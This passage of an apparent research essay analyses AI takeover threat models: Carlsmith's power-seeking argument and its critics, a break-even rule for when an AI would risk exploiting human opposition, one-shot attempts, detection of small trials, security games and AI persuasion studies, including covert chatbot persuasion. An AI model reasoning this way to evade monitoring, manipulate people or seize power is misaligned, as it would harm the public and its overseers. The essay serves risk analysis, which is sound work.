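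"General strength" also means more here than it does in poker. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines advanced capabilities as outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, and lists persuasion alongside science, hacking and political strategy. A system with all these abilities would already be good at predicting people. Libratus won without that skill in a game that did not require it, so its success gives only limited support to the takeover argument.

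Carlsmith also stresses that a system's success depends on its opposition as well as on its own abilities. A system that outperforms the best individuals may not outperform organisations that have the best technology, including other AI systems. Carlsmith expects people to respond to serious incidents with product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and notes that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power.

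These corrections could still fail. Capabilities might advance too quickly for people to learn from incidents, and governments and companies might keep using systems they knew were risky because the benefits were large. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so incidents could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. In May 2022, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

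Critics question whether a system that could seize power would choose to. A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* quotes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, could better reach its goals with more power, but that this does not show it would try to disempower humanity. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also challenges mathematical results that others have used to support the argument that AI systems would seek power.

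Matthew Barnett argues in the same comments that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, because a system could become rich through trade and compromise and then buy much of what it wanted. Barnett limits this argument to violent or unlawful takeovers, and concedes that it does not cover people handing over control voluntarily. Another commenter replies that a system whose values barely overlapped with ours would see almost no value in the peaceful alternatives we could offer.

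Carlsmith responds that the report did discuss incentives, but accepts that its discussion of why agents seek power was among its weakest parts. Carlsmith adds that people also seek power when it is easy enough to get. For example, few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

### The break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements are connected. Suppose a system can either exploit its model of the opposition or choose a safe alternative. Exploiting gains g more than the alternative if the model is right, and loses l relative to it if the model is wrong. If the model is right with probability q, the average advantage of exploiting is

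qg − (1 − q)l

This is positive only if

q > l / (g + l)

| Loss if wrong, compared with gain if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times as large | 75% |
| Ten times as large | 10/11, or about 91% |
| A hundred times as large | 99% |

The value of the safe alternative affects both g and l. Suppose a system values complete success at 100 and failure at 0. If cooperating with people is worth 50, the system has 50 to gain and 50 to lose, so it needs a probability of success above 50%. If cooperating is worth 90, it has only 10 to gain and 90 to lose, so it needs a probability above 90%. Barnett in effect argues that cooperation would be worth a great deal to an AI system, which makes the required probability high. The commenter who expects almost no overlap in values puts the value of cooperation near zero, so even a small chance of success would be enough.

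A complicated plan also makes a high q harder to reach. If a plan depends on ten independent predictions about people, each 95% likely to be right, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Even at 99% each, the chance that all ten are right is 90.4%, just below 10/11. Real predictions are rarely independent, and a good plan might survive a few mistakes. But a plan that depends on the reactions of many parties needs far more accurate predictions than a single bet in a card game.

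The rule treats q as fixed, but opponents can influence it by pretending to be weak, as in Li and Huang's bait-and-punish test. People who suspected a system was studying them could also mislead it. The most reliable protection in poker was to limit l by checking the worst case before playing a strategy. Nobody knows how to calculate the worst case in a conflict without fixed rules, so an exploiter could not be sure how much it was risking.

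### When there is only one attempt

A poker program that misjudges an opponent loses some chips and keeps playing, but a system that people would shut down after a failure could not try again. The break-even rule still applies if the system maximizes its average result, but l now includes everything it could have gained later by waiting or cooperating. A risk-averse system would require an even higher probability than the rule gives.

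An AI system with only one attempt also can't estimate q in the usual way. It might have a lot of data about how people normally behave but little about how they would respond to a serious attempt to override them. Johanson and Bowling's poker counter-strategies failed for a similar reason when they were built from records of self-play.

Smaller trials would provide better data but could reveal the plan. If each trial had a 5% chance of being noticed, people would notice at least one of twenty about 64% of the time. Waiting gives the system more time to learn, but also gives people more time to improve their monitoring and build other AI systems that could oppose it.

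People can adapt to an exploiter only if they get another turn, and a successful takeover would not give them one. The argument that exploitation provokes a backlash therefore applies best to repeated, limited attempts. To prepare for a final attempt, people would have to rely on what they had learned from tests and earlier, less serious incidents. Carlsmith calls such incidents warning shots, and doubts that they would be enough on their own.

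### Guarding targets against human attackers

No experiment can test these arguments directly. Security games offer some evidence on the narrower question of whether planning against human opponents works better with a model of their behaviour. In these games, a defender has too few guards to protect every target and commits to a random schedule. An attacker learns how often each target is guarded and then chooses one to attack.

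Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 3 points at the larger target or 1 at the smaller, and the attacker gains the same amount. An attack on a guarded target gains nothing. If the guard protects the larger target 75% of the time and the smaller one the rest of the time, the defender loses 0.75 points on average whichever target the attacker chooses. No other schedule guarantees a smaller average loss.

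Real attackers do not always choose the better target. The quantal response model assumes that they choose it more often the more attractive it is. If U(t) is the attacker's average payoff from target t, the probability of attacking t is

e^(λU(t)) / Σ_s e^(λU(s))

The attacker chooses at random when λ is zero and almost always makes the best choice when λ is very large. With λ = 1, the defender does better by guarding the larger target 90% of the time. Attacking the larger target then earns 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the smaller one, but the model predicts that 35% of attackers will still choose the larger target.

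| Time spent guarding the larger target | Average loss if the model is right | Average loss to a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Trusting the model lowers the defender's loss by about 0.06 if the model is right and raises it by 0.15 if the attacker chooses perfectly. By the break-even rule, the defender should trust the model only if it is more than about 71% likely to be right.

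Attackers and defenders often value targets differently, so even an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender. A schedule designed for a perfect attacker might leave a valuable target exposed because another looks slightly more tempting to the attacker. MATCH, a robust method, limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker does not make the best choice. Although MATCH does not use a model of human behaviour, *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, calls it the best algorithm up to 2013. The survey also describes a later version of quantal response that predicted people's choices more accurately. In this version, attackers weigh visible features, such as a target's reward and how often it is guarded, instead of calculating an average payoff.

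Accurate prediction does not always lead to the best defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) used records of people attacking in games with 8 or 24 targets, with 30 to 45 attacks per game. The usual approach fits a model to the attacks, then plans a defence. The new method instead trained the model to produce good defences, so prediction errors that did not affect the defence mattered less. It beat an improved version of the usual approach in most comparisons, by up to 33%, but not when trained on fewer than 10 of the 8-target games. When trained on only two 24-target games, the usual approach barely beat a defender who used no information about the attackers.

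Modelling human error can also make a defence more robust. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studied a defender who uses deception to protect a network, and modelled the attacker with quantal response instead of assuming a perfect attacker. The resulting defences held up better when the attacker differed from what the defender had assumed, because a quantal response model gives some probability to every choice, so the defender does not rely completely on one prediction. However, these results were calculated for a case study, and the value of λ came from research on physical security instead of real cyberattacks.

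These results favour combining models with protection against their errors, which also worked in poker. They generalise only slightly beyond their setting. The rules and targets were fixed, and in the 2019 experiments the recorded attacks came from people who never faced the new defences and so could not adapt to them. The computer was also the defender, whereas an AI system trying to overcome human opposition would more often have to predict organised defenders who could add new protections during the game.

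### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Persuasion experiments more directly compare general ability with knowledge of particular people. Researchers can give a language model information about the person in some conversations, withhold it in others, and compare how far people change their minds.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without the information they were 22% higher, which could be due to chance. GPT-4 was more persuasive with the information than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper originally reported a significant difference, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim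 in their *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error.

Much larger experiments found a small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They tried three ways of personalising the conversations, including telling the model what the person thought and why. On average, personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

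Studies of advertising have found similar results. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of personality-based advertising. People's online activity predicted only about 5% of the variation in their personalities, and tailored messages had a negligible effect on behaviour. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* found that personalised advertisements written by language models did not significantly increase engagement on Meta's platforms.

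*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, cites research in which messages matched to people's personalities or values outperformed generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in one of its two studies. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, just as poker counter-strategies based on a wrong model of the opponent did worse than play that used no model.

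These results suggest that an AI system does not need a detailed profile of each person to persuade people, but they do not show that it needs no model of people at all. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so even their generic arguments draw on knowledge of what people tend to find convincing. Most of the experiments also used only basic information about each person, such as age, political views or a short explanation of an opinion. Knowing what a particular official feared or what two allies disagreed about might be far more useful in a real conflict.

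### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence for general ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems used the same general strategy with everyone, which was to provide information. The study measured effects in points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

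| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

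AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to similar lengths and speeds, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

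The AI system's advantage extended to a small decision about real money. People could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

The ability to out-argue champions one at a time would be valuable in a conflict, but the experiments tested it under favourable conditions. Participants had agreed to talk and had little at stake, and nobody argued the other side. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that experienced negotiators or politicians, or people the audience already trusts, might persuade better than the people they tested.

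### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In ordinary life, a persuader first has to get people to discuss the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of normal use, they divided participants into three groups for another eight. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

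If support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a yes vote, the covert chatbot moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21. On a scale that combined three questions, the covert chatbot's effect was just large enough to detect, but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

Part of the explanation is lack of opportunity. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features that encouraged discussion of the economy. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who received more persuasive messages did not change their minds more. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict how many openings each participant would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted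 openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. A brief remark during a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

The covert chatbot had information about which side each person was on, but this was of little use without opportunities to argue. For a system trying to overcome opposition, access to people may matter more than predicting how they will respond.

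Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work even less well on more divisive issues, because people's views on basic income are relatively easy to change. But they deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it to be more persuasive. A determined company might achieve more, and even a very small effect could matter in a close election. The experiment measured the average opinion of thousands of voters, so it does not show how easily a system could influence a few people with the authority to approve its plans or shut it down.

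### How people respond to persuasion

People given the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them. They used it about as much as the others did during the eight-week study, but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it afterward. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds, but it would be easier to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could find covert persuasion by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

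Warnings can also help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would argue for had no clear additional effect. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so they seem to have become more careful about these conversations without rejecting AI.

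This supports the view that people can make exploitation less profitable once they know about it. In the break-even rule, if the possible loss stays at ten times the original gain, halving the gain raises the required probability from 91% to 95%. But about half of the persuasive effect remained, and participants read the warning just before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning would still work weeks later, or against a model that tried to overcome people's suspicion.

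Most persuasion experiments also leave out the strongest defences. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that such research usually measures changes of opinion in people who have no choice about exposure, not whether they consider the outreach legitimate. People who distrusted a system could refuse to talk to it, ask someone else for advice or demand that its operator withdraw it, but only if they recognised what it was doing and had time to act.
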